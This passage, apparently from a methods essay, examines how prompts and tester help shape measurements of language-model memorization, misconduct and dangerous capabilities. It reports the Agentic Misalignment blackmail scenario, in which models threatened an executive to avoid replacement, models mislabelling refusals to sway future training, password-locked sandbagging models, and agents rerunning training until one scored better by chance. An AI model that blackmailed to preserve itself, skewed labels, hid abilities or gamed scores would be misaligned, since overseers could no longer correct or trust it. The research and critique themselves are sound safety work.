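The long runs do not depend on the coverage score. Each comes from a single output, and Cooper accepts them as genuine extraction. Even if a summary made every word 90 percent predictable, the chance of reproducing a run of 467 words would be about 4 in 10²². It would still be negligible after a hundred attempts for every excerpt in the book.

The long runs come from many books, not just a few famous ones. In the experiment with books by the same author, GPT-4o produced a run of more than 50 words from over half of the 30 books. However, some of the most striking lengths in the paper are not runs of this kind. The 3,761-word "memorized block" from *The Hunger Games* is a stretch of the book that the program pieced together from many outputs, and the model did not necessarily write all of it in one go.

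The models sometimes responded to a summary of one excerpt with text from elsewhere in the book, which is further evidence against leakage. This was true of 39.9 percent of the runs longer than 20 words for GPT-4o, 21.1 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14.3 percent for DeepSeek V3.1. In *Midnight's Children*, 23 different summaries led to text from the same excerpt. A summary of one scene might supply the characters' names for another, but it would rarely supply more than 20 words of exact wording.

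Liu and colleagues also emphasize the close agreement between the three models in which books, and which words within them, were covered. This is weaker evidence than it looks. All three models received the same summaries, so leakage from them would tend to produce the same matches in each, as would common phrases. The agreement would be more informative if the researchers had calculated it only for long runs.

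The long runs show that the models had stored these passages, but not where the passages came from. Liu and colleagues searched two large collections of web pages for the longest runs. About 90 percent of the runs longer than 150 words were missing when the search required identical capitals and punctuation, but only about 13 percent were missing when it ignored these differences. A model could therefore have learned many of the passages from quotations or copies on the web. Training on whole books is also plausible, though unproven, because 80 of the 81 books are in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection.

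The longest run of text that GPT-4o reproduced from *The Handmaid's Tale* rose from 18 words to 425 after the researchers fine-tuned it on another author's novels. It had therefore stored this text before the fine-tuning. OpenAI's ordinary chatbot did not have this extra training, so its users would not have seen the 425 words as a result of this experiment.

### Text supplied and text returned

The second method gave much more help, as a rough comparison shows. Suppose Ahmed and colleagues supplied 20 words of the Harry Potter novel. Liu and colleagues' summaries of *The Hunger Games*, which has about 100,000 words, would total about 50,000 words.

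| | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Harry Potter | GPT-4o, *The Hunger Games* |
|---|---|---|
| Text supplied | About 20 words of the book | About 50,000 words of summaries |
| Words of the book matched | 76,001 | About 79,000 |
| Matched words per word supplied | About 3,800 | About 1.6 |
| Total output | 78,422 words | About 10 million words |
| Minimum length of a match | 100 words | 5 words |

The comparison counts each summary once, although the researchers sent it 100 times. It also leaves out the fine-tuning, which used several thousand excerpts from Murakami but no text from *The Hunger Games*.

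A low ratio doesn't always make the evidence weak. A 467-word run from a summary of about 250 words has a ratio of less than 2, but the summary could not have determined so many exact words. A ratio above 1 doesn't prove memorization either, as the tests of the adversarial compression ratio showed. The comparison is most useful as a warning that short matches need a control when the tester supplies half a word for every word of the book. The control shows what a model could have worked out from the prompt alone.

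The difference also affects what someone without the book could obtain. The first method would require only the book's opening words, and almost 97 percent of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's output was text from the novel in the right order. The second would require the book itself to write the summaries, find the matching fragments among ten million words and put them in order. Cooper estimates that the GPT-4o experiments cost about $11,500 for all 81 books, or roughly $140 a book.

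## Removing parts of the prompt and testing again

Tests with unseen books and retrained models help to separate what a model stored from what the prompt supplied, but they don't show which part of the prompt mattered. To find that out, a tester can keep the model fixed, delete or replace one part of the prompt, and run the test again. This method, called ablation, requires no training data or second model, so outsiders can use it on commercial chatbots.

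In the simplest ablation, the tester varies how much of the text, or how many hints, the prompt contains and plots how often the output appears at each level. A sudden jump suggests that one hint was decisive, while a steady climb suggests that many hints each contributed a little. The plot should include the rate with no supplied content, because the tester needs that baseline to measure the effect of the first hint.

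For memorized text, the curve usually rises, as it did for *Beloved*. *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini et al., 2023) showed that longer prefixes lead to more extraction.

### Why single deletions can mislead

Suppose a model has to break into a practice server. One hint names the file that contains the flaw, and another describes the type of flaw. The model succeeds at these rates:

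| | File not named | File named |
|---|---|---|
| Type of flaw not given | 0% | 5% |
| Type of flaw given | 5% | 60% |

When a tester starts with both hints and deletes either one, the success rate falls from 60 percent to 5 percent. Each hint therefore seems to be worth 55 percentage points, but the two together would then be worth 110 points, more than the 60 percent success rate. A tester who starts with an empty prompt and adds one hint would conclude that each is worth only 5 points.

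Both testers measured correctly, but the hints interact, so neither has a fixed value of its own. The size of the interaction is the rate with both hints, minus the two rates with one hint, plus the rate with none:

60 − 5 − 5 + 0 = 50 points

Shapley averaging would give each hint 30 points and hide the fact that neither does much alone.

In other cases, either of two hints in the prompt might be enough to produce the output without the other. Deleting only one of them would then not change the result.

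The safe method is to test every combination, but each added element doubles the number of combinations. Two hints require four tests, and ten require 1,024. At 100 runs per test, ten hints would take more than 100,000 runs, so testers with long prompts have to search more selectively.

### Searching for a minimal removal

Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026), in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior*, automated such a search. Their program looks for a set of words or sentences without which the output would lose some characteristic, such as being toxic. It works as follows:

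1. It runs the full prompt many times, and a classifier scores each output. The search continues only if the combined score is above a chosen threshold.
2. It masks each element of the prompt in turn by replacing it with underscores, then runs the prompt again.
3. If masking one element brings the score below the threshold, that element counts as an explanation.
4. It then tries combinations of the remaining elements, smallest first, until it has found five explanations or run out of time.

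The program searches for irreducible removals, where no smaller part of the removal would have been enough. A prompt can have several such removals.

Whether a word in the prompt explains the output depends on the threshold the tester sets. When Goethals and colleagues asked GPT-2 for "a horrible short story about a dog", the stories were negative on average. Without the word "horrible", the average became positive, but many of the stories were still negative. "Horrible" therefore explains the negative average, but a tester who wanted negative stories to be very rare would need a different explanation, and there might not be one.

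For toxicity, the researchers ran 1,000 prompts 100 times each on two open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 2 1B. Most prompts never produced a toxic output, and OLMo's overall rate was 0.6 percent. For the prompts with the highest rates, they searched for removals that would bring the rate below 5 in 100. The removals they found averaged about 1.1 words.

One of these prompts described an article on the news site Breitbart that urged readers to fly the Confederate flag. OLMo's continuation was toxic in 6 of 100 runs, and masking either "Confederate" or "call" reduced this to 0. Llama's continuation was toxic in 9 of 100 runs, and masking the first word, "Under", reduced this to 0.

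Chance could produce some of these results. If a prompt's true rate is 6 percent, 100 new runs of the unchanged prompt will produce fewer than five toxic outputs about 28 percent of the time. Even if masking did nothing, four or five of the 17 words in the Breitbart prompt would then appear to explain the toxicity. The five words reported for OLMo had counts of 0 or 1, which are too low for chance to be a likely explanation. But "Under" and "call" are odd words to blame for toxicity. A row of underscores may disrupt the text enough to change the continuation, whichever word it covers.

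Replacing words avoids this difficulty. In another experiment, OLMo continued news headlines, and a classifier judged whether each article leaned right. Goethals and colleagues identified twenty words that often explained a right-leaning article, then chose 100 new headlines that contained many of them. About 50 percent of the articles leaned right. After the researchers substituted synonyms, such as "legal case" for "lawsuit", the figure fell to 31 percent. The headlines kept roughly the same meaning, so the wording itself affected how often the articles leaned right.

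The search can also detect redundancy. When the researchers masked whole sentences to make stories less negative, the average explanation contained more than two sentences. One prompt included the sentences "Any infringement on dog ownership is immoral" and "Any use of coercion against a person's dog is immoral". Masking both lowered the average negative score for OLMo's stories from 0.99 to 0, but neither was an explanation by itself, so deleting one sentence at a time would have missed them.

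The choice of model also matters. A prompt containing the phrase "band of merry Trump-" led to toxic text in 27 of 100 runs with Llama but only 3 of 100 with OLMo. The prompt was the same, so the difference came from the models. Goethals and colleagues also point out that their method is poorly suited to a model's default behaviour. If a model leans right whatever the prompt contains, removing parts of the prompt won't change the result. A search that finds no effective removal is therefore evidence that the cause lies in the model.

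### Adding text before a memorized passage

Testers can also add material and see whether a result still holds. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* did this with 50,000 passages of web text that were probably in the models' training data. For each passage, the researchers measured the probability of a 32-token suffix given the passage's prefix, first with the prefix alone and then with another document before it. A passage counted as extractable if the probability was above about 1 in 10 million.

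For Llama 3 8B, the overlap between the two sets of extractable passages gives the number that changed when the added document was on a related subject:

| Prefix length | Extractable alone | Lost with the document | Gained with the document | Extractable with the document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 tokens | 116 | 28 | 7 | 95 |
| 64 tokens | 384 | 23 | 26 | 387 |
| 128 tokens | 659 | 24 | 37 | 672 |

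With 64-token prefixes, the total number of extractable passages rose by only three, although 49 passages changed status. A tester who compared only the totals would have concluded that the document made almost no difference. Most passages remained extractable either way, and this share increased with prefix length. Most of the changes were among passages already close to the threshold.

The probabilities of a few passages changed much more. Given the opening of Keats's "Ode on a Grecian Urn", Llama had about a 1 in 1.7 billion chance of producing the next lines. After the researchers added a document that began with a question about a word for someone who loves silence, the chance rose to about 1 in 6,700. The probability of some standard wording from a business directory fell from 6 percent to almost zero after an unrelated question about statistics. The model's weights did not change,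 so the drop cannot mean that the model had lost the wording.

The researchers used no matched controls, and some of their extractable passages may not be memorized. In one example, the prefix already contains most of the suffix because someone pasted the same sentences twice in a forum post, so a model could complete it by copying. The comparison still shows how the added document changed the probability, but the totals in the table are not reliable counts of memorized passages.

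### Counting the prompts that recover a passage

If a model produces a passage after one prompt, that prompt may have contained the answer. Dang and Mohaisen (2025), in *Memories Retrieved from Many Paths*, therefore proposed counting how many different prompts produce the passage. They reason that many prompts will produce a text the model has memorized, but very few will produce one it has not.

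The method first measures how well the model continues the passage from openings of different lengths, giving more weight to the shorter ones. This score is multiplied by the passage's length in tokens and rounded up to give the number of prompts required. A program then searches for that many prompts, starting from a different random point each time, and the prompts must differ in meaning by a set amount. The passage counts as memorized if the search finds the required number. In a sample of 900 web passages, that number averaged 2.62.

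Dang and Mohaisen tested this on 95 famous quotations with the Pythia models. For the 6.9-billion-parameter version, the search succeeded in 90 percent of attempts on quotations classified as memorized and 10 percent on the others. The method classifies a quotation as memorized when the search succeeds often enough, so a higher success rate in the memorized group is almost guaranteed. Dang and Mohaisen nevertheless present the difference as statistical support for the method.

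A test with altered quotations is more informative. The researchers changed at most two words in each quotation, and the share classified as memorized fell from 84 percent to 3 percent. For 94 of the 95 altered versions, the search found a prompt that produced the original quotation instead. This is hard to explain unless the model had stored the exact wording.

However, the altered quotations are not ideal controls, because the model's memory of the originals competes with them and may make them harder to obtain than ordinary unseen sentences. The researchers also tried 1,000 random strings of tokens and never found a prompt for any of them, but random strings are much harder to produce than fluent prose. A similar search found a prompt for Jalen Brunson's unseen sentence by including some of its words. Running a search several times could repeat that mistake, so the method still needs a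 test on fluent text the model never saw.

The format of the prompt also matters. By this measure, the chat-trained version of Llama 2 7B had memorized 89.5 percent of the quotations when the prompts were plain text, but only 20 percent when they included the markers that separate a user's message from the chatbot's reply. The weights were again the same. If a company reports a low extraction rate for its chatbot, this format may be the main reason.

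### The blackmail scenario

Removing parts of the prompt and testing again is more contentious when the supplied material is a story and the output is misconduct. In June 2025, Anthropic, which develops Claude, published *Agentic Misalignment* (Aengus Lynch et al.). In the study's best-known test, an AI agent called Alex has access to the email of an invented company. The messages reveal that a new executive is about to have Alex replaced and is having an affair. Alex's instructions give it the goal of serving American interests, but the company is adopting a global strategy.

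Many models threatened to reveal the executive's affair unless he cancelled their replacement. Fortune (2025) reported blackmail rates of 96 percent for Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80 percent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta, and 79 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

The scenario combines a conflict over goals with a threat of replacement. Anthropic varied both, and *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) reports that some models still resorted to blackmail even when the replacement model had the same goals as Alex. A conflict over goals was therefore not necessary for those models to blackmail.

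Ugwuanyi (2026), in *Blackmail at 8 Billion Parameters*, tested all four combinations on smaller models, with 100 runs of each:

| | Gemma 3 12B | Ministral 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal conflict and threat | 28% | 18% | 3% |
| Goal conflict only | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Threat only | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Neither | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The results for Gemma and Ministral follow the same pattern as those for the two hints. The threat and the goal conflict each produce little blackmail alone, and deleting either one removes nearly all the blackmail they produce together. It would therefore be wrong to conclude from a single deletion that either one was the sole reason for the blackmail.

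Ugwuanyi writes that the behaviour "completely disappears" when either pressure is missing. This is slightly too strong, because zero cases in 100 runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent. For the same reason, the difference between 3 percent and 0 for Llama could easily be chance. The pattern also varies between models: in later runs of the scenario, DeepSeek Chat used blackmail 24 percent of the time with the threat alone.

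All four versions kept the affair and the access to email, so the table does not show how much those contributed. They probably mattered a great deal, since a model cannot threaten to reveal an affair it has no record of. In the version with both pressures, Ministral mentioned using the affair or some other form of coercion in its written reasoning in 99 of 100 runs, but sent a threat in only 18.

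Ugwuanyi also tested a version of the instructions that allowed every strategy, explicitly including the use of personal information about "key stakeholders", and ended with "Do not hold back." Ministral's blackmail rate rose from 18 to 68 percent and Gemma's from 28 to 61 percent. An instruction to protect human safety lowered the rates to 8 and 15 percent. Ugwuanyi interprets the 68 percent as evidence that the default behaviour had been hiding an existing capability. But Ministral had already shown that capability by using blackmail in 18 of 100 runs. The higher figure measures how readily Ministral uses blackmail when its instructions come close to suggesting it.

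The permission did not have this effect on every model. Microsoft's Phi-4 went from no blackmail to one case in 100, and Qwen 2.5 7B stayed at zero. All the models received the same wording, so the wording alone cannot explain Ministral's 68 percent.

### Changing one sentence in a labelling task

The blackmail scenario has many parts, and removing one can make the rest of the story less coherent. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) report a cleaner ablation in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*. They gave models transcripts in which a Claude model had refused an instruction, usually for ethical reasons, such as that complying would have assisted mass surveillance. The models only had to label whether the Claude model had complied, and the correct answer was always "non-compliant".

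The standard prompt contained a sentence explaining that developers would use transcripts with this label to discourage similar behaviour in future models. The researchers then either reversed the consequence, so that it applied to the "compliant" label, or removed the sentence. Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label at these rates, with 90 attempts in each condition:

| Stated consequence | Wrong labels |
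|---|---|
| "Non-compliant" label discourages refusals | 85.6% |
| No consequence stated | 27.8% |
| "Compliant" label discourages compliance | 16.7% |

The transcripts and the correct label stayed the same, so the sentence about training caused most of the errors in the standard condition. It helps to reverse the consequence as well as remove it. If any mention of training had confused the model, the reversed sentence should also have raised the error rate, but the rate fell.

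The effect of the sentence depended on another part of the prompt. The original instructions did not define compliance precisely, and some models reasoned that an ethical refusal complied with a higher-level rule. When the researchers used a stricter definition that ruled out this reading, Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels in the standard condition fell from 85.6 to 6.7 percent. In 75.6 percent of attempts it gave no valid label, mostly because it declined to choose. Refusals had mostly replaced wrong labels, which a tester who counted only wrong labels would have missed, so the model was still responding to the consequence.

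The researchers chose transcripts about issues that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Under the standard prompt, GPT-5.5 and the other companies' models gave wrong labels in 1.1 to 14.4 percent of attempts. Lynch and colleagues warn that these models might do worse on topics chosen with them in mind, so the figures are not a ranking.

### Whether the scenarios steer the models

Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, criticized the blackmail study and similar research on "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its developers did not intend. They compared this research with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Herb Terrace, one of the ape researchers, reviewed recordings of a chimpanzee called Nim and found that the trainers had supplied part of the behaviour they were looking for by unconsciously prompting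 many of the signs.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the blackmail study has a similar fault. The story gave the model a goal, put it under strong pressure, closed off other ways of meeting the goal and provided the material for a threat. They accept that the models can produce harmful behaviour in such a story, but argue that the result gives little indication of how readily a model would do so in a less contrived situation, or how often it would happen in practice.

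Many of these scenarios give a model conflicting instructions, and researchers treat any departure from one of them as a sign of scheming. Summerfield and colleagues also want researchers to test simpler explanations, and suggest a harmless version in which a model is told to recommend one dessert but learns that another is better. If the model switches between desserts as often as it switches between goals in the original scenario, the conflict explains the switching and the menacing details did not contribute to it.

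Researchers involved in the blackmail study reply that they never presented it as an estimate of how models ordinarily behave. They were searching for situations in which safety training fails, and a single failure disproves the claim that a model never behaves this way. Nobody had told the models to blackmail anyone, so the test differs from a jailbreak that asks for the harmful act. The researchers accept that a model may be continuing what looks like a fictional plot. They think this might explain the failure but doesn't excuse it, since developers do not want a model to blackmail someone whenever its circumstances resemble a thriller.

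This reply is enough to defend the claim that the models can blackmail without being told to. It does not justify citing the 96 percent figure as a propensity, and the researchers agree that claims about propensity need careful controls. Ugwuanyi's four combinations provide some of those controls. In these tests, access to an executive's secrets was not enough to make Gemma or Ministral resort to blackmail at a noticeable rate. The tests do not address the complaint that the story is contrived, because every version uses the same invented company and the same affair.

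### Newer models and the limits of a zero

The original rates are out of date for some companies' models. Lynch and colleagues write that Anthropic has since made substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. In 2026 runs of the scenario, recent Claude and GPT models blackmailed in at most 1 percent of attempts, while DeepSeek V3.2 did so in 94 percent.

*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) shows how a very low rate of harmful behaviour can make an ablation uninformative. The researchers repeated the blackmail scenario, and another about leaking company secrets, to test whether a new way of structuring a model's reasoning would reduce harmful actions. They had stated beforehand that the test could not measure whether their method helped if no model acted harmfully under ordinary prompting. The models clearly refused to leak the secrets under both kinds of prompting. In the blackmail scenario,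 many responses under the new method were unfinished, apparently because the model reached its length limit while refusing.

If a model never shows the behaviour in a scenario, removing part of the prompt cannot lower the rate, so the test doesn't show whether that part matters in other scenarios. *Narration-of-Thought* concludes that a proper test would need harder and less public scenarios. Descriptions of published scenarios may end up in training data. A model could then refuse because it has learned that particular story, and still behave badly in a new one. It may also recognize the story as a test.

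Even a well-chosen scenario doesn't measure how often its elements occur together in ordinary use. As with prefixes and memorized passages, the rate of a behaviour in ordinary use depends on both how often the situation arises and how often the model produces the behaviour in it. If an agent blackmails someone in 28 percent of such situations, and such a situation arises in one deployment in a thousand, blackmail would occur in about one deployment in 3,600.

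## Capability tests in which the model is given help

People who want something dangerous from a model will give it tools, let it try again and correct its mistakes. A safety test of what they could obtain therefore has to include such help, or it would understate the risk. METR (2024), an organisation that evaluates AI agents, advises testers to use the highest-performing version of a model and its scaffold, and to check that the model follows instructions and uses its tools in the right format, since a failure for those reasons is weak evidence about whether the model can do the task.

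Helping a model show what it can do is called elicitation, and the help can go too far by supplying the capability being tested. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say that a model has a capability if some "reasonable" prompt brings it out, meaning one that does not itself provide the capability. To test whether a model can translate French words, a tester may ask it to imitate a professional translator, but may not paste a French–English dictionary into the prompt.

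### From tools to further training

Most help takes one of six forms, which differ in what a real user would need in order to provide the same help:

| Help | What the tester adds | What a user would need |
|---|---|---|
| Tools and retries | A terminal, web search, more attempts | Money, and a way to recognize success |
| Division into steps | An order in which to do things | A workable plan |
| Hints | Facts about this particular task | Those facts |
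| Choice among candidate actions | An expert's judgement at each step | An expert who stays for the whole task |
| Worked examples | Solutions to similar problems | Those solutions |
| Further training | Many examples or marked attempts | The same, plus the means to fine-tune the model |

Tools and retries seldom supply any of the answer, but they can change a score greatly. A model that succeeds in 30 percent of independent attempts scores 30 percent if the tester averages three attempts, and 66 percent if the tester counts the best of the three. The best-of-three figure is appropriate for a hacker, who can see whether a break-in worked, but not for someone following a chemical recipe who cannot tell a good answer from a bad one.

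Models usually score higher when they use more computation, so a single score gives only part of the result. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, a report published with the model, includes a curve of scores at different levels of reasoning effort. METR (2026) bases a family of capability measures on two such curves, one for an AI agent and one for a human, with the resources used measured in money, tokens or time.

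### Guided and unguided runs

The other forms of help can contain part of the answer. *Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect of one of them on 40 tasks from hacking competitions. In these competitions, teams break into practice systems to find a secret string called a flag. In unguided runs, the agent received only a description and some files. In guided runs, it first had to answer a series of questions that led towards the flag.

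In one task, the agent had to get past a login page that asks for one-time passwords. GPT-4o incorrectly answered the second question, which asked for the file containing the flaw. The third question revealed that file by asking which operator in "google2fa.php" was vulnerable. GPT-4o answered this and the remaining questions correctly and found the flag. The run counts as a guided success and earns four fifths of the credit for individual steps, although the tester had told GPT-4o which file contained the flaw.

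With one attempt per task, some of the results were:

| Model | Flags found, unguided | Flags found, guided | Steps answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 17.5% | 15.0% | 43.9% |
| GPT-4o | 12.5% | 17.5% | 28.7% |
| OpenAI o1-preview | 10.0% | 10.0% | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 7.5% | 15.0% | 20.5% |

One task is worth 2.5 percentage points, so with guidance Llama captured three more flags and Claude captured one fewer. Differences this small could easily be due to chance. The action limits also differed. An unguided agent could take up to 15 actions, while a guided agent could take five per question and so had only five for the flag itself. The comparison therefore does not isolate the effect of the hints.

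The effect of a tool also depended on the model. When Zhang and colleagues counted the best of three attempts, a more flexible terminal raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's unguided score from 17.5 to 20 percent and lowered GPT-4o's from 17.5 to 10. A tester who uses one scaffold for every model may therefore underestimate some of them. With the more flexible terminal and guidance, Claude reached 27.5 percent and solved a task that had taken the fastest human team just over two hours. Without guidance, no model solved a task that had taken people more than 11 minutes.

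These scores are out of date because all the models are from 2024, but the benchmark is still in use. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) ran 39 of the challenges with three submissions per challenge and two tools, and averaged the scores over three runs. Its scores are not directly comparable with the best-of-three scores from 2024, even for the same tasks.

Even generous hints may raise a model's score only a little. Epoch AI, a research group, tested models from 2026 on a card game with 21 objectives. In the basic version, agents played ten times and kept their own notes. In the assisted version, they also received all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of. The advice added between 2 and 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, which Epoch AI considers a modest gain for help that "essentially hands models the answer key". Even with the advice, Claude Opus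 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro all stayed well below the expert human score of 20, so a lack of advice was not their only problem.

### Multiplying the success rates of steps

Suppose a task has five independent steps and a model succeeds at each one half the time. It completes the whole task in 0.5⁵, or 3.1 percent, of runs. If the tester does two of the steps, the rate rises to 0.5³, or 12.5 percent, which is four times as high, so the help was worth two bits. A tester who tested the model on each step separately and averaged the results would report 50 percent. This gap between success on single steps and on whole tasks is why o1-preview could answer nearly half the questions in Cybench but find only a tenth of the flags.

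Phuong and colleagues used this arithmetic in *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024) to estimate success rates too low to observe directly. They divided a task into milestones, started the agent at each one as if it had completed the earlier ones, and multiplied the results:

P(task) = P(milestone 1) × P(milestone 2, given 1) × … × P(milestone n, given the earlier ones)

The formula is exact, even if the steps are not independent, if every successful run passes the milestones in that order and the tester measures each rate in the situations the agent would have reached by itself. The tester assumes independence when they start each step from a prepared state and assume that the rate would be the same in a continuous run.

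Multiplying the success rates for separate steps can give an estimate that is too low if success at each step depends on the same cause. Suppose the agent completes all five steps in the half of its runs where it recognizes the server's software, and none in the rest. Testing each step from a fresh start would give five rates of 50 percent and an estimate of 3.1 percent, while the true rate is 50 percent. If evaluators completed the first two steps for the agent, it would still finish the task in 50 percent of runs. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) gives a two-step version of this case. Prepared states can also make the estimate too high, because the second step may be easier after a person's tidy solution to the first than after the agent's own untidy work.

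The agent may also find a route that skips a milestone. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) compared milestone estimates with the success rate in 100 complete runs on each of ten tasks. When a run counted only if the agent passed every milestone in order, the true rate fell inside the estimate's 97.5 percent confidence interval for nine tasks. When only the final answer counted, the true rate fell inside the interval for just three tasks, and the milestone method consistently underestimated it. The researchers had chosen highly sequential tasks, which should have favoured the method.

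When an agent gets repeated attempts, its chance of success also depends on how much progress each failure destroys. Suppose a task has four steps and each attempt at a step succeeds with probability 0.1 percent. If every failure sends the agent back to the beginning, its chance of finishing within 100 attempts is about 1 in 10 billion. If it keeps the steps it has completed, the chance is about 4 in a million.

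Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues applied this to a result published by Phuong and colleagues. Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.0 Ultra had each failed all ten unguided runs at every milestone of a four-milestone task, and Phuong and colleagues gave an upper bound of less than 1 in 2,700 on the chance that one complete run would succeed. From the same forty failures, Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues calculated how many attempts at single milestones an agent could make with its chance of finishing the task still bounded below 1 percent. The limit was 185 attempts if every failure erased all progress and 10 if failures erased none. Both figures assume that the prepared states represent those an agent would reach, which the test cannot check.

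### What an expert's choices are worth

When an agent fails even at single milestones, Phuong and colleagues have the model propose several next actions, and an expert chooses one that looks likely to make progress. An expert who picks one of 8 candidates supplies up to log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information per choice, or up to 60 bits over 20 choices.

The words "up to" matter, because many choices are easy. Suppose that each candidate has probability q of making progress, independently of the others, and that the expert always recognizes one that would. The model proceeds with probability q without help and 1 − (1 − q)⁸ with it, so:

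value of the choice = log₂([1 − (1 − q)⁸] / q)

| Chance that one candidate makes progress | Chance with the expert | Value of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 2.95 bits |
| 30% | 94.2% | 1.65 bits |
| 90% | Almost 100% | 0.15 bits |

Phuong and colleagues measured the help in each choice differently. They ranked the candidates by the probability the model gave them and counted choosing number i on the list as log₂(i(i + 1)) bits of help. The first candidate counts as 1 bit, the second as 2.6 and the eighth as 6.2. To estimate the model's unaided success rate, they added up the bits and halved the probability once for each bit.

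Højmark and colleagues object that the expert method counts a full bit for even the first candidate, however easy the step. If a model would succeed unaided 90 percent of the time at each of a task's 20 steps, its true success rate is 0.9²⁰, or about 12 percent, but the method cannot give an estimate above 1 in a million. In their experiments, the method's estimates had little correlation with the true rates and were too low for every task, which in a safety test would make a model look less dangerous than it is.

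Even a correct count of the bits supplied would not measure how hard the help is to replace. If a user can check each step, the expert's 60 bits save little effort, because trying all 8 candidates at each of 20 steps takes at most 160 checks. If the user can only check whether every choice was right by testing the finished product, the same 60 bits are indispensable, because there are 8²⁰ combinations, or about a billion billion. Even a single yes-or-no answer, which supplies at most one bit, may be impossible to get without a laboratory.

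### Did training reveal the ability or teach it?

It is harder to measure how much worked examples and further training contribute, because their effects extend beyond one task. If a model fails at first and succeeds after fine-tuning, the tester may have revealed an existing ability or taught a new one. The difference affects the risk, because a user may be able to bring out a hidden ability with a few examples, while teaching a new one generally takes more data.

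Greenblatt and colleagues studied this with models whose ability they had hidden themselves:

1. They took a capable model, such as Deepseek 7B for writing code.
2. They trained it to answer well if the prompt contained a password ("This problem is quite special, read it carefully!") and otherwise to imitate the poor answers of a much smaller model, Pythia 1B.
3. They fine-tuned this locked model on good answers, without using the password, and measured how much of its performance returned.

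On tasks with long answers, such as code and mathematics, training on a single example was often enough to restore most of the hidden performance. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred. Training on 512 examples from one group of problems usually recovered as much performance on the other groups as training on examples from all of them, even when each group had its own password. Examples on one subject can hardly teach the facts of another, so the training must have brought out knowledge the model already had.

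The same experiments include a rough control, a model that never had the ability. To obtain the poor answers, the researchers had first trained Pythia 1B to imitate a strong model on a tenth of the problems, which is more than 380 for coding, and it still performed poorly. Deepseek 7B recovered most of its coding ability from far fewer examples, which suggests that the examples alone did not provide that ability. But Deepseek 7B is about seven times larger, and a larger model might learn a new skill faster. A closer control would be a model of Deepseek 7B's size that had never learned the skill and performed equally badly at the start.

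Greenblatt and colleagues also trained locked models on Pythia's poor answers, to see whether any kind of training would weaken the lock. This training raised scores slightly on two of the four tasks. The effect accounts for only a small part of the gain from good examples. Still, a small improvement after fine-tuning is weak evidence that the model learned something from the examples.

The researchers recovered most of the locked models' coding ability without worked examples, by repeatedly training the models on their own attempts, marked only as right or wrong. Each mark supplies at most one bit of information, far less than a full solution. This method worked less well for mathematics because the locked model imitated Pythia so closely that it rarely produced a correct solution to reward.

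A password is an artificial way to hide an ability, and perhaps an easy one to undo. In a toy experiment with very small models, Greenblatt and colleagues found that locks present from the start of training took two to four times as many examples to undo as locks added by fine-tuning. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (November 2026) describes a stronger lock that also changes the model's internal representations when the password is missing. The paper reports that a prefill, with no examples or training, partly restored the hidden ability.

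Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, set out to make hidden abilities harder to recover. They trained a model to find security flaws in code but to report only those that a weaker model would also find. They had to show that the model still had the ability, because otherwise a failure to recover it would prove nothing. Their evidence was the model's private reasoning, in which it often identified the flaw that it left out of its answer.

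Fine-tuning early versions of the model on text unrelated to security, such as answers to everyday questions written in the style of a pirate, exposed their hidden ability to find software flaws. Pirate talk contains no information about software flaws, so a gain from it must come from an ability the model already had. Tests like this are a useful addition to a control model because they need no second model. In the final version, neither persistent prompting nor this unrelated training exposed the ability. A tester who tried only those methods could have concluded that the model could not find the harder flaws, so failing to elicit an ability does not prove that it is absent.

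Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, propose measuring in bits how much a model absorbs from fine-tuning:

excess = sum over all examples of (surprise before training on the example − average surprise of the final model on new examples)

Suppose two models both start with a surprise of 10 bits per answer and end at 2 bits after 100 examples. One falls to 2 bits after the first five examples, so its excess is 5 × 8 = 40 bits. The other improves steadily, with an average excess of 4 bits per example, or 400 bits in all. We would expect the first pattern if the ability was already present, but the pattern doesn't prove that it was. A single example can also reveal a simple rule that the model did not know, and a model may improve quickly at first just by learning the required format. The work of Donoway and colleagues is theoretical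 and uses toy models as illustrations.

### Answers the model already knew

A score can also be misleading when the prompt contains no help, if the model learned the answer during its original training. Owen and Bye (2026), in *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, describe an Epoch AI test that had this problem. AI agents had to invent a method for improving a language model after its initial training. The standard of comparison was SDPO, a method human researchers had recently published, in which a model learns from its own mistakes.

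GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 had not seen the SDPO paper. Each had 3,000 hours of GPU time and no internet access. Fable 5's method brought no improvement. Sol's method achieved 35 percent of SDPO's gain on a generous reading, but only 15 percent at equal running times, because it made training much slower. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and the researchers excluded those gains.

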